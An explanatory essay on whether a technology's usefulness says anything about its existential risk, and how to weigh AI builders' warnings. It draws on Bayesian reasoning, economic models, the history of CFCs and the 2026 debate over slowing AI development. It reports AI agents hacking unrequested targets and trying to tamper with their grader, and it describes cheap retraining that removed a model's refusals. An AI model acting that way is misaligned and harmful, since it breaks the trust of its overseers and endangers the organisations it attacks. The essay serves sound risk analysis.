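# Whether a technology's usefulness says anything about its existential risk, and how to weigh warnings from the people who build it

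## The two questions and the statements that raised them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can estimate this risk from past cases, as insurers do with house fires. People who argue about whether a technology carries an existential risk therefore rely on indirect evidence. Two common kinds are how useful the technology is in daily life and what its builders say about it. A builder is a person or company that designs or sells the technology, including current and recently departed employees.

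Each kind of evidence raises a question. The first is whether a technology's usefulness is evidence about its catastrophic potential, meaning its ability to cause harm on an existential scale, however likely it is to do so. Some people reason that a program that helps with homework and tax returns is clearly harmless. Others conclude from its mistakes that it is too weak to hurt anyone. Still others argue that anything so useful must be powerful, and that anything so powerful must be dangerous.

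The second question is how much a builder's warning should change a listener's mind when the builder has money and reputation at stake. Artificial intelligence is the main case, since the people who run the leading AI companies have publicly said that their technology might escape human control, and some of their staff have said that it might kill everyone. Answering both questions would show how much weight to give two very common kinds of argument, but not how dangerous AI is.

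### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio is a standard measure of how strong a piece of evidence is. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Take a smoke alarm that also sounds for toast. Suppose it goes off on 90 of every 100 evenings when the kitchen is on fire, and on 10 of every 100 evenings when there is no fire and someone has burnt the toast. The likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9. To use it, multiply:

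odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Somebody who put the odds of a fire that evening at 1 to 1,000 and then hears the alarm should raise them to 9 to 1,000, a probability of a little under 1%. The cause is probably burnt toast, but a fire is now about nine times as likely as before, which is reason enough to get up and look. Silence is also evidence, because the alarm stays quiet on 10 of 100 evenings with a fire and 90 of 100 without. The ratio for silence is therefore one ninth, and the odds of a fire drop to 1 to 9,000.

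Now suppose the landlord moves the alarm right above the toaster, where it sounds every evening whether or not there is a fire. The ratio is 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the noise is no evidence of fire, however loud it is. The alarm gave false alarms in its old place too, but those did not make it worthless, because an alarm becomes worthless only when it sounds as often without a fire as with one.

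The same arithmetic applies to the two questions about technology. Someone who says AI executives would issue their warnings whether or not the danger was real is claiming that the ratio for those warnings is 1. To support that claim, they need to estimate how probable the warnings would be if the danger were real and how probable they would be if it were not. Likewise, someone who calls everyday usefulness irrelevant is claiming that technologies with catastrophic potential are useful about as often as technologies without it.

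### Putting a number on doom

AI researchers often summarize their view of the danger as p(doom), their stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The definition leaves unclear which disasters count as comparable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects several of the best-known figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 25%, but his figure was for things going "really, really badly". That could include outcomes that most people survive, so the figures are not all estimates of the same outcome.

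People also interpret the numbers differently inside and outside AI companies. Axios noted that inside one, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. People outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker give a 10% chance of a crash, odds at which hardly anyone would board the plane.

### The statement of May 2023

Worry about machines escaping human control is much older than today's AI companies. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026), the Associated Press reporter Alex Veiga traces it to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that machines would one day take control from people. Later that decade, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who like Turing had no AI product to sell, warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that nobody would be able to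 stop them.

The *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, was the first joint warning about extinction signed by the AI industry's leaders. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, wrote and circulated the one-sentence statement. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". They gave no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, and they asked for no particular policy. The Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to open up discussion and show those who shared the concern how many others did.

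The builders who signed included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Amodei, and other senior figures at their companies and at Microsoft. Many of the other signatories were not builders. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, along with AI scientists at universities, such as Yoshua Bengio. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. It also noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. On the day the statement came out, the Los Angeles Times asked in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether it was a marketing ploy.

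Signing the sentence did not commit anyone to slowing down. Two months earlier, Musk and many others had called for a pause in AI development in a separate letter. Amodei later wrote that a pause had made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous model would behave.

### September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Days later Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into three organisations, and Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. A series of warnings followed in September, most within a single week.

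The first statement was *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026 by Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Pachocki wrote that internal results led him to strongly expect that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. He called for "extreme caution". He thought no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He considered the best argument for moving quickly to be that defenders will need powerful AI to protect against dangerous AI. He described the danger as people losing control of the future, but did not mention extinction or give a probability.

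Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning, and two senior colleagues who stayed at the company backed him. Both replies appear in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on overseeing advanced models, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years, and that the more senior people are generally more worried. But Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low, according to Hindustan Times' *'We really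 believe AI could kill all humans'*, and fears a superintelligence that emerges from recursive self-improvement.

Paul Christiano published his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) on 9 September, the day OpenAI announced that he had joined the board of its non-profit. According to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and later worked on evaluating AI models for the US government. In his statement, Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" that rapid acceleration leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and he did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that "most people could die" if somebody built a superintelligence without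 better alignment than exists today and humanity then lost control of it, and he expected the first to lead to the second. He was very unsure about timing, and thought that fully automating AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years. He also asked outsiders to judge OpenAI and every other developer by behaviour and results that they can verify.

The longest argument for slowing down, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), followed on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, and he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their performance.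 He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would fall well short of an existential disaster, but he expected the possible damage to grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

Amodei's plan has three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access to the company that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law prevents this. Third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. The plan does not involve halting the training of models, and Amodei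 expects progress to still feel fast.

Altman agreed the same day. In a post that Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reproduces, he promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access. On 14 September he wrote in more detail that AI development should go more slowly than it could, without stopping, because evaluations and monitoring take time. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* summarises the two dangers he named: humans could lose control of AI, or one person, company or country could gain too much power through it. OpenAI now writes safety cases, explicit arguments that a step is safe enough to take, before training runs that it expects to raise a model's capability significantly. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), he would welcome federal rules but saw no need to wait for them. What pacing means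 in practice is still unsettled. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman walked his employees through three different proposals that the industry has discussed.

According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the heads of Google DeepMind and Musk's company SpaceXAI also endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours.

These warnings also discuss AI's usefulness. Amodei opens his essay by predicting that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he says the risks are serious because the technology is so powerful. Pachocki treats usefulness and danger as arising in the same way, since an AI only has to beat humans at enough things, not at everything, to become "very useful or very dangerous".

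### Builders who disagree

An opinion column in the Financial Express sets out statements from people who are not alarmed, including some builders. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, a supplier of much of the computing hardware for AI, has called predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense". He regards the failures so far as engineering problems that people can manage safely, and sees "zero chance" that AI ends the world by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in a long manifesto published in August that the concerns are overstated, and that the bigger danger is a single company or government controlling the technology. Outside the industry, President Trump has dismissed the fear of rogue AI as a hoax.

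The two camps contradict each other less directly than the headlines suggest. Huang's "zero chance" covers the period to 2030 and Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers a decade, so both could logically be right, although it is hard to imagine either man accepting the other's figure. Zuckerberg's main worry is one of the two that Altman named. Huang and Zuckerberg are builders too, and their businesses depend on how the public and governments see AI, so if warnings from interested parties should be discounted, their reassurances should be as well.

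Coxon insisted in his resignation post that the fear inside the companies was not a marketing stunt, and Hubinger said Coxon was correct. If they are telling the truth, the people who give these warnings believe them. That would not settle whether AI will do what they fear, since sincere people with long experience of a subject are sometimes wrong about it.

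## What everyday usefulness can and cannot show about catastrophic potential

Usefulness can enter an argument about a dangerous technology in three ways. It can be evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. It can lead to wider adoption, which changes how much harm the technology could do. And it can be a benefit that people weigh against the risk when deciding whether to keep using the technology.

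Suppose a town council asks an engineer how likely an old bridge is to collapse, and the engineer replies that the bridge saves every commuter twenty minutes a day. That benefit may justify keeping the bridge open at a small risk. It also leads more people to use the bridge, so a collapse would kill more of them. But it is hardly evidence about the chance of a collapse, which is what the council asked about. The council could easily vote to keep the bridge open without noticing that the engineer hadn't answered its question.

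People can just as easily swap the questions when discussing AI. For example, when asked how likely AI is to kill everyone, someone might reply that it finds new drugs and writes software. If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within ten years, the reward for continuing to develop it is enormous, but his forecast gives no reason to think that people are less likely to lose control of it.

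### How much risk the benefits could justify

Economists have tried to calculate how much risk a given benefit is worth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones of Stanford built two models to examine how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in exchange for very fast economic growth.

In the simpler one, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, five times the rate that the United States has averaged for the past 150 years. Each year of using the AI also carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Another year of AI is worth having as long as

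yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

Jones measures the value of a year of life in multiples of what a person consumes in a year. For the United States he puts it at 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1%, multiplying it by 6 gives 6%, which is less than the 10% growth, so the society should use the AI. If the chance is 2%, the result is 12%, and the society should never switch it on.

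As the AI makes people richer, each year of life becomes worth more to them, so eventually they should stop running it. How soon depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, the society should then run the AI for 40 years. It would have a one in three chance of going extinct in that time, and would be 55 times richer if it survived. When gamma is 2, wellbeing can't rise above a certain level, however rich people become. At the same yearly risk, the society should then stop after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the total risk of extinction has reached 4%.

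The second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the moment people adopt the AI. Jones calculated the largest chance of extinction at which the gamble is still worth taking:

| What AI brings if it goes well | Gamma close to 1 | Gamma of 2 | Gamma of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
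| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With a gamma of 2, Jones finds that unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%. An average American life today scores 6 on a scale where death scores 0 and unlimited wealth scores 7, so going from 6 to 7 would be worth a one in seven chance of death, or about 14%. But once Jones discounts future years, ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide about half of that improvement anyway, so the acceptable risk is half as large.

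Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than money does. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extinction also takes away years of life, so the limit on how much extra money is worth doesn't apply to this comparison. Caring more about future generations can therefore raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only unlimited wealth, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, it rises from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

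Jones did not offer these figures as a verdict on AI. He described the yearly risks in his first model as "completely made up", and he left out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. His models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think a 10% chance of extinction is much worse, so they would want lower limits.

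The growth rate and the chance of extinction are separate inputs in both models. Someone who learns that AI is more useful than they thought should accept a somewhat larger risk, but they need other evidence to estimate how large the risk is. Jones suspects that usefulness and risk go together in the real world, since the kind of AI that could transform living standards also seems the most likely to be dangerous. But he assumes this at the outset and does not test it in the models.

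The same reasoning can also guide spending on safety. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones starts from the $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's yearly output per head. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) reports his estimate that the best level of spending on reducing AI risk is at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that reducing the risk is worth the money even if the risk is low. So a large benefit does not by itself favour going ahead quickly, because people can spend some of it on making the technology safer.

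### Three inferences and their premises

Arguments that treat usefulness as evidence usually leave a premise unspoken.

Some people argue that a technology is safe because it helps people every day. This argument relies on the unstated assumption that a technology capable of catastrophe would probably not be so helpful, or would have done terrible harm by now.

People who argue that a useless technology is harmless point to its failures. They say, for example, that an AI that miscounts the letters in a word is not going to overthrow anyone. They assume that a technology that fails at easy tasks must also lack the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe.

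The argument that a widely useful technology is dangerous works only if the power that makes it useful would also make it dangerous. The reasoning is that only a powerful technology could be useful for so many things, and powerful technologies can cause catastrophes. But "powerful" can mean something different in each claim. An antibiotic is powerful against bacteria, but it does not follow that it could bring down a government.

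The likelihood ratio gives a way to test all three. With "dangerous" as shorthand for having catastrophic potential, the formula is

odds of danger after learning that it is useful = odds before × P(useful | dangerous) / P(useful | not dangerous)

where P(useful | dangerous) means the probability that a technology is useful, given that it is dangerous.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 imaginary technologies are dangerous, so one picked at random has a 1% chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that 90% of the dangerous technologies are widely useful, compared with 60% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Then 9 dangerous technologies and 594 harmless ones are widely useful. Learning that a technology is widely useful therefore raises the probability that it is dangerous from 1% to 9 out of 603, or about 1.5%.

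With these numbers, it is a mistake to infer safety from usefulness, because learning that a technology is useful raises the probability that it is dangerous. The inference would work if dangerous technologies were useful less often than safe ones. If only 3 of the 10 dangerous technologies were useful, for example, learning that a technology is useful would lower the probability of danger to 0.5%. People who make this argument therefore need a reason to think that dangerous technologies tend to be useless, and it is hard to think of one.

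In this example, usefulness is evidence of danger, but only weak evidence, because so many harmless technologies are useful too. Even if all 10 dangerous technologies were useful, the ratio would be only 100/60, and the probability would stay below 1.7%. Raising the probability from 1% to 50% would take a ratio of 99, which means that at most about 1 in 99 harmless technologies could be widely useful. The real share is much higher, since many harmless technologies, such as ordinary kitchen tools, are widely useful.

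A lack of wide usefulness is the most informative observation in the example. Only 10% of the dangerous technologies are not widely useful, against 40% of the others, so the ratio is a quarter and the probability of danger falls to about 0.25%. This gives some support to people who find a clumsy technology reassuring. But one of the 397 technologies without wide use is still dangerous, and the calculation covers only the technology as it is today, when the next version may not be clumsy.

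These percentages are invented, and different ones would give different answers. Describing the usefulness more precisely can also make it much stronger evidence. Many harmless things are "widely useful", but very few can do most office jobs without supervision. If half of dangerous technologies could do that and only 1% of harmless ones could, the likelihood ratio would be 50, which would raise a 1% probability of danger to about 34%. But that evidence would come from a specific capability rather than from usefulness in general.

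### Measuring the ability directly

Once somebody has measured what a technology can do, its usefulness may provide no further evidence about its catastrophic potential. Statisticians call this screening off, which means that knowing one fact makes another uninformative about the question. In an example from *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024), Jacob flips a coin many times to find out whether it favours heads, and his dog sometimes barks when it sees heads. If Jacob had his eyes shut, the barking would give him a rough idea of how often heads came up. But he has counted the heads, so the barking makes no difference to his estimate.

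Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 technologies are dangerous, and that a catastrophe requires one particular ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. All 10 dangerous technologies have this ability, but so do 90 of the others, which are harmless for some other reason.

| | Widely useful | Not widely useful |
|---|---|---|
| Has the ability, dangerous | 9 | 1 |
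| Has the ability, not dangerous | 81 | 9 |
| Lacks the ability | 513 | 387 |

An observer who knows only that a technology is useful estimates a 1.5% probability that it is dangerous, as before. If a test then shows that the technology has the ability, the probability rises to 10%, because 9 of the 90 useful technologies with the ability are dangerous. The probability is the same for useless technologies with the ability, since 1 in 10 of them is dangerous. If the test shows that the technology lacks the ability, the probability falls to zero, because none of the technologies without it is dangerous, including the 513 useful ones.

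Real tests are less reliable than this one. They can miss an ability, so usefulness keeps some value as a clue. If customers report that a program regularly does something its maker's tests found it could not do, the customers may well be right. People also rarely know exactly which abilities a catastrophe would require. Still, a good test of a relevant ability should count for far more than any number of satisfied customers, and such tests exist for AI.

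Screening off applies only to usefulness as evidence. Even with a perfect test of an ability, we wouldn't know how many people will use the technology or what they will connect it to, and usefulness strongly affects both. A fault in an AI system can do far more damage if thousands of companies have given the system access to their bank accounts and machinery than if nobody wants it and it stays in the laboratory. Sales also help pay for a more capable successor. Wide use also helps safety in some ways, because a million users will find faults that a small group of testers missed.

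### Useless dangers tend to disappear

Societies don't keep every technology they invent, and this selection can create a link between usefulness and danger that wasn't there before. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) argues that activities with great benefits may be high or low in risk, but activities with little benefit are unlikely to be very risky, because society would have banned them if they were.

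If inventors produce 400 technologies, 100 for each combination of useful or useless and dangerous or safe, usefulness does not predict danger, because half of the useful technologies and half of the useless ones are dangerous. If governments then ban 90 of the 100 that are both useless and dangerous, half of the useful technologies are still dangerous, but only 10 of the 110 remaining useless ones are, or about 9%. Someone who looks only at the technologies still in use would find that useful ones are more likely to be dangerous, even though no technology has changed.

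Finucane and colleagues presented this relationship as a hypothesis and did not measure it. Their experiments examined why people tend to believe the opposite, that useful things carry little risk. The argument is plausible for dangers that everybody knows about. Few people defend a poison that has no other use, while cars kill people every day and remain legal because so many people need them. But even well-known dangers with little use are not always banned, as the continued sale of cigarettes shows.

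The argument is much weaker for existential risk, because governments can ban only what they recognise as dangerous. If nobody has noticed that a useless technology could cause a catastrophe, it stays on the market along with the harmless ones.

Customers also filter out some dangerous products, which is probably why inferring safety from usefulness sounds like common sense. A kettle that gives people electric shocks gets bad reviews and soon disappears from the shops, so the kettles people find useful are mostly safe. But customers are good at noticing immediate harm to themselves and much worse at noticing harm that falls on strangers or takes thirty years to appear.

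### What a record of safe use shows

People often trust a useful technology because of its record. If it has been used a billion times without a catastrophe, it seems reasonable to expect none the next time.

Statisticians use the rule of three to calculate how much a clean record shows. If none of n uses did harm, one can be 95% confident that the chance of harm per use is at most 3/n. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations. If the chance of harm in one operation is r, the chance of n operations without harm is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives almost exactly 3/n when n is larger than about 30. Any higher risk would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time.

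Eypasch applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The risk could still have been as high as 0.4% in the largest series and 12% in the smallest.

A billion harmless uses are much better evidence than a few hundred operations. They suggest the chance of harm is at most 3 in a billion per use. But popular technologies go on to have far more uses. That limit still allows for 3,000 harmful events in the next trillion uses, and a single event would be enough if the harm were extinction.

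The 3,000 is an upper limit and should not be read as a forecast, because a perfectly safe technology would also have a clean record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit in further calculations to be cautious may give misleading results. It recommends using everything known about the event, including how it might come about. For example, the rule of three alone cannot rule out that the trillionth pair of reading glasses will cause a catastrophe, but nobody should worry about this, because there is no plausible way for glasses to cause one.

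Harm may also have gone unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises checking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects, how many patients it followed and for how long. A six-week drug trial, for example, cannot detect a cancer that takes ten years to develop.

The rule also assumes that the uses are independent and that future uses will resemble past ones. For AI the second assumption is the bigger problem, because companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones and giving them more freedom to act. A billion harmless conversations with a chatbot show that a single conversation with it is very unlikely to cause a disaster. If the chance were one in a million, there would have been about a thousand disasters by now. But most of the worried builders are warning about something else. Hubinger, for example, is worried about a future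 superintelligence. He and someone who thinks AI will never be dangerous would both expect today's chatbots to get through a billion conversations without ending the world, so this record gives little reason to prefer either view.

Extinction raises one more difficulty, because no one survives to find their own extinction in the historical record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) concluded in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate risks from that record will systematically underestimate catastrophes that kill all observers, such as the largest asteroid impacts.

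Thomas thinks this is a mistake. Suppose a man looks for ten people over the age of 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned almost nothing about the diet, because he chose people who were still alive. But if he had randomly chosen ten young people on the diet and all had lived to 100, he would have good evidence that it was healthy. Thomas grants that humanity's situation is not exactly like either case, but he argues that its survival is still evidence that deadly catastrophes are rare, because humanity would probably not have lasted this long if they were common. In his model, this evidence cancels out the bias that Ćirković and colleagues describe, so the historical record becomes a reliable guide again.

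If Thomas is right, people can take some comfort about asteroids and volcanoes from the long history of life on Earth. But his argument requires many past generations, and the AI systems people worry about have existed for a few years at most. Their record is too short to be very reassuring, whichever side is right about the bias.

### Four cases, and the story of CFCs

Real technologies exist for every combination of usefulness and danger. Reading glasses are useful and have no known catastrophic potential. A lava lamp is equally harmless but has little practical use.

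A lack of everyday use doesn't show that something is harmless. Stocks of smallpox virus have almost no everyday use, but an escape could kill a great many people, though probably not everyone. Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people who caught it, and routine vaccination ended decades ago. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and the only known stocks are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, where scientists use them for research.

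Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were in use for more than forty years before anyone discovered they were dangerous. They came onto the market around 1930 as a refrigerator coolant that was much safer in a kitchen than the gases it replaced, because it neither burned nor poisoned people. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, insulating foam and solvents for cleaning electronics. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning*, they became a $28-billion-a-year industry and an essential part of modern life.

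In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to CFCs after people release them. As Maxwell (1997) explains, the gases drift up to the stratosphere, where they release chlorine that turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. Because the chlorine is a catalyst, the reaction does not use it up, and one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

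No record of safe use could have revealed this. The owners of a billion spray cans could truthfully have reported that nothing bad had happened to them, because the harm depended on the total amount of gas in the air and appeared years later, miles above their heads. Molina and Rowland found the danger by asking what the chemical does. How well a refrigerator worked had no bearing on the chemistry, but the gas's usefulness increased the damage because it led people to release so much of it.

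CFC manufacturers defended their products partly by pointing to their usefulness. According to the timeline in Smith (1998), DuPont, the largest manufacturer, argued in the 1970s that the science was too weak to justify regulating a whole class of "demonstrably useful chemicals". A full-page advertisement from 1975, quoted in EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, read, "Before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence, more facts are needed." This had some merit as an argument about what to do, because the theory was new, nobody had yet seen any damage, and a ban would have been expensive. But the usefulness of the chemicals and the value of the industry did not make Molina and Rowland any more likely to be wrong.

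DuPont also promised in its 1975 advertising to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. But the Greenpeace paper *Du Pont* cites a trade magazine that quoted the company's chairman that summer dismissing the theory as "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense".

According to Smith, newer models in the late 1970s and early 1980s predicted less damage than Molina and Rowland had, which seemed to support the manufacturers. DuPont stopped funding work on substitutes and led the industry's opposition to further controls. Then, in 1985, British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica every spring, which suggested that the original theory might have understated the damage.

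In September 1986 DuPont changed its position. It still saw no immediate hazard in current emissions, but it accepted that every model now predicted significant ozone loss if emissions grew to between three and five times that level. Because production had begun to rise again, the company thought it prudent to limit emissions worldwide. DuPont now accepted that a product that seemed safe at its present scale could become dangerous as more people used it.

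Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut CFC production. When American senators asked DuPont early the next year to stop making CFCs, the company answered that the evidence did not call for dramatic reductions. Within weeks it reversed itself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, the company said new findings had convinced it that the treaty's 50% cut was too small, and it called for a total phase-out of the most damaging CFCs.

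The damage to the ozone layer was worldwide but did not come close to an existential disaster, partly because governments acted. Even so, the phase-out was slow. DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995, although it had said that stopping would have no meaningful effect on its profits. Smith quotes DuPont as saying that customers still depended on the chemicals and that the US government had asked it to continue.

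## Whether the skills that make AI useful also make it dangerous

Some people argue that the general abilities that make an AI model valuable, such as reasoning, planning and writing code, also make it capable of harm. Similarly, the skill a locksmith uses to let people back into their own homes can also get the locksmith into anyone else's.

A dual-use skill or tool can serve both helpful and harmful ends. If AI's main skills are dual use, a model that gets better at useful work should also get better at dangerous work, even if nobody trains it to do harm, and researchers can test whether this happens. But a dangerous ability causes a catastrophe only if the world's defences fail to stop it, and people who accept that AI is dual use disagree about how well those defences will work.

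### Helpful and dangerous knowledge

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that AI's usefulness and its danger have a common cause. He assumes that somebody has already built a superintelligence and asks what would follow. He argues that people will want an AI that understands the world as deeply as possible, because such understanding leads to new medicines and materials. But the search for helpful truths can also turn up dangerous ones. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine but also helped lead to nuclear weapons, and Nielsen thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the weapons.

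AI companies try to make their models useful but not dangerous by training them to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen doubts that this can work for long, because armies, companies and hobbyists will disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Refusals are also easy to remove. He cites a 2023 experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining a freely available model to make it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. The experiment is good evidence that removing refusals is cheap, but much weaker evidence that the models of 2023 could have helped anyone succeed in a laboratory.

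Extinction would also require what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that such a technology exists. Nobody knows of one yet. Nielsen suspects that one exists, but an acquaintance he greatly respects thinks it extremely unlikely, and Nielsen admits that neither of them can prove it. If there is one, an AI that speeds up science might find it centuries earlier than people would have.

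This would be true whether or not the AI obeyed its owners, so Nielsen thinks the debate pays too much attention to machines escaping control. People who find such an escape implausible often dismiss existential risk altogether, when they should also consider what other people might do with so much power. Nielsen even worries that alignment research brings the dangerous abilities closer by making AI easier to sell.

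Nuclear weapons support only part of Nielsen's argument. Building them required understanding the physics, but that was not enough. The physics has been widely known for decades, yet fewer than ten countries have the bomb. Nielsen himself suggests that the main obstacle is getting the nuclear material. His argument is therefore much stronger if AI can also help people get around such practical obstacles.

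### Ability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, put much more weight on these obstacles. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compared AI to electricity, and they have since defended it in a newsletter of the same name. They expect AI to change society profoundly, but slowly. Companies first have to turn a new ability into a product, then people have to learn to use it, and then organisations and laws have to adapt. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks are well known.

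Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's ability from its power. A model might know how to run an airline better than any manager, but it can't run one until somebody puts it in charge. They argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. In their view, society can therefore manage the risks when it deploys AI, and needs to worry less about how fast the models improve.

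This argument is more convincing about jobs than about weapons. The journalist Derek Thompson made a similar distinction in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agreed that AI would affect employment slowly but feared that it could quickly become dangerous in many new areas. Kapoor and Narayanan replied to him in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, acknowledging that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. A hospital may need years to approve a new program that a criminal can start using immediately. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

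Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly hopeful about this because of what happened with earlier hacking tools. For years, programs have automatically found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download many of these programs for free. Defenders used them too, with better access to their own systems than attackers had, and software became more secure. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had the advantage for a while and could have it again. They think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, is important but not sufficient.

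They propose making society more resilient, meaning better at withstanding attacks and recovering from them. They prefer this to restricting powerful models because they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Nielsen agrees that societies have usually dealt with new technologies by fixing problems as they arise, and he expects this to keep working in the short term. But he fears that a superintelligence would create new dangers faster than institutions could respond.

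The disagreement is largely about speed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the resulting models would make today's claims about what AI cannot do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that obstacles outside the AI would remain, but they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself. AI already helps build its successors, as Amodei wrote in September 2026. That makes rapid progress in ability more plausible, but it does not show how quickly an AI could overcome obstacles in the physical world.

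### Hacking, biology and persuasion
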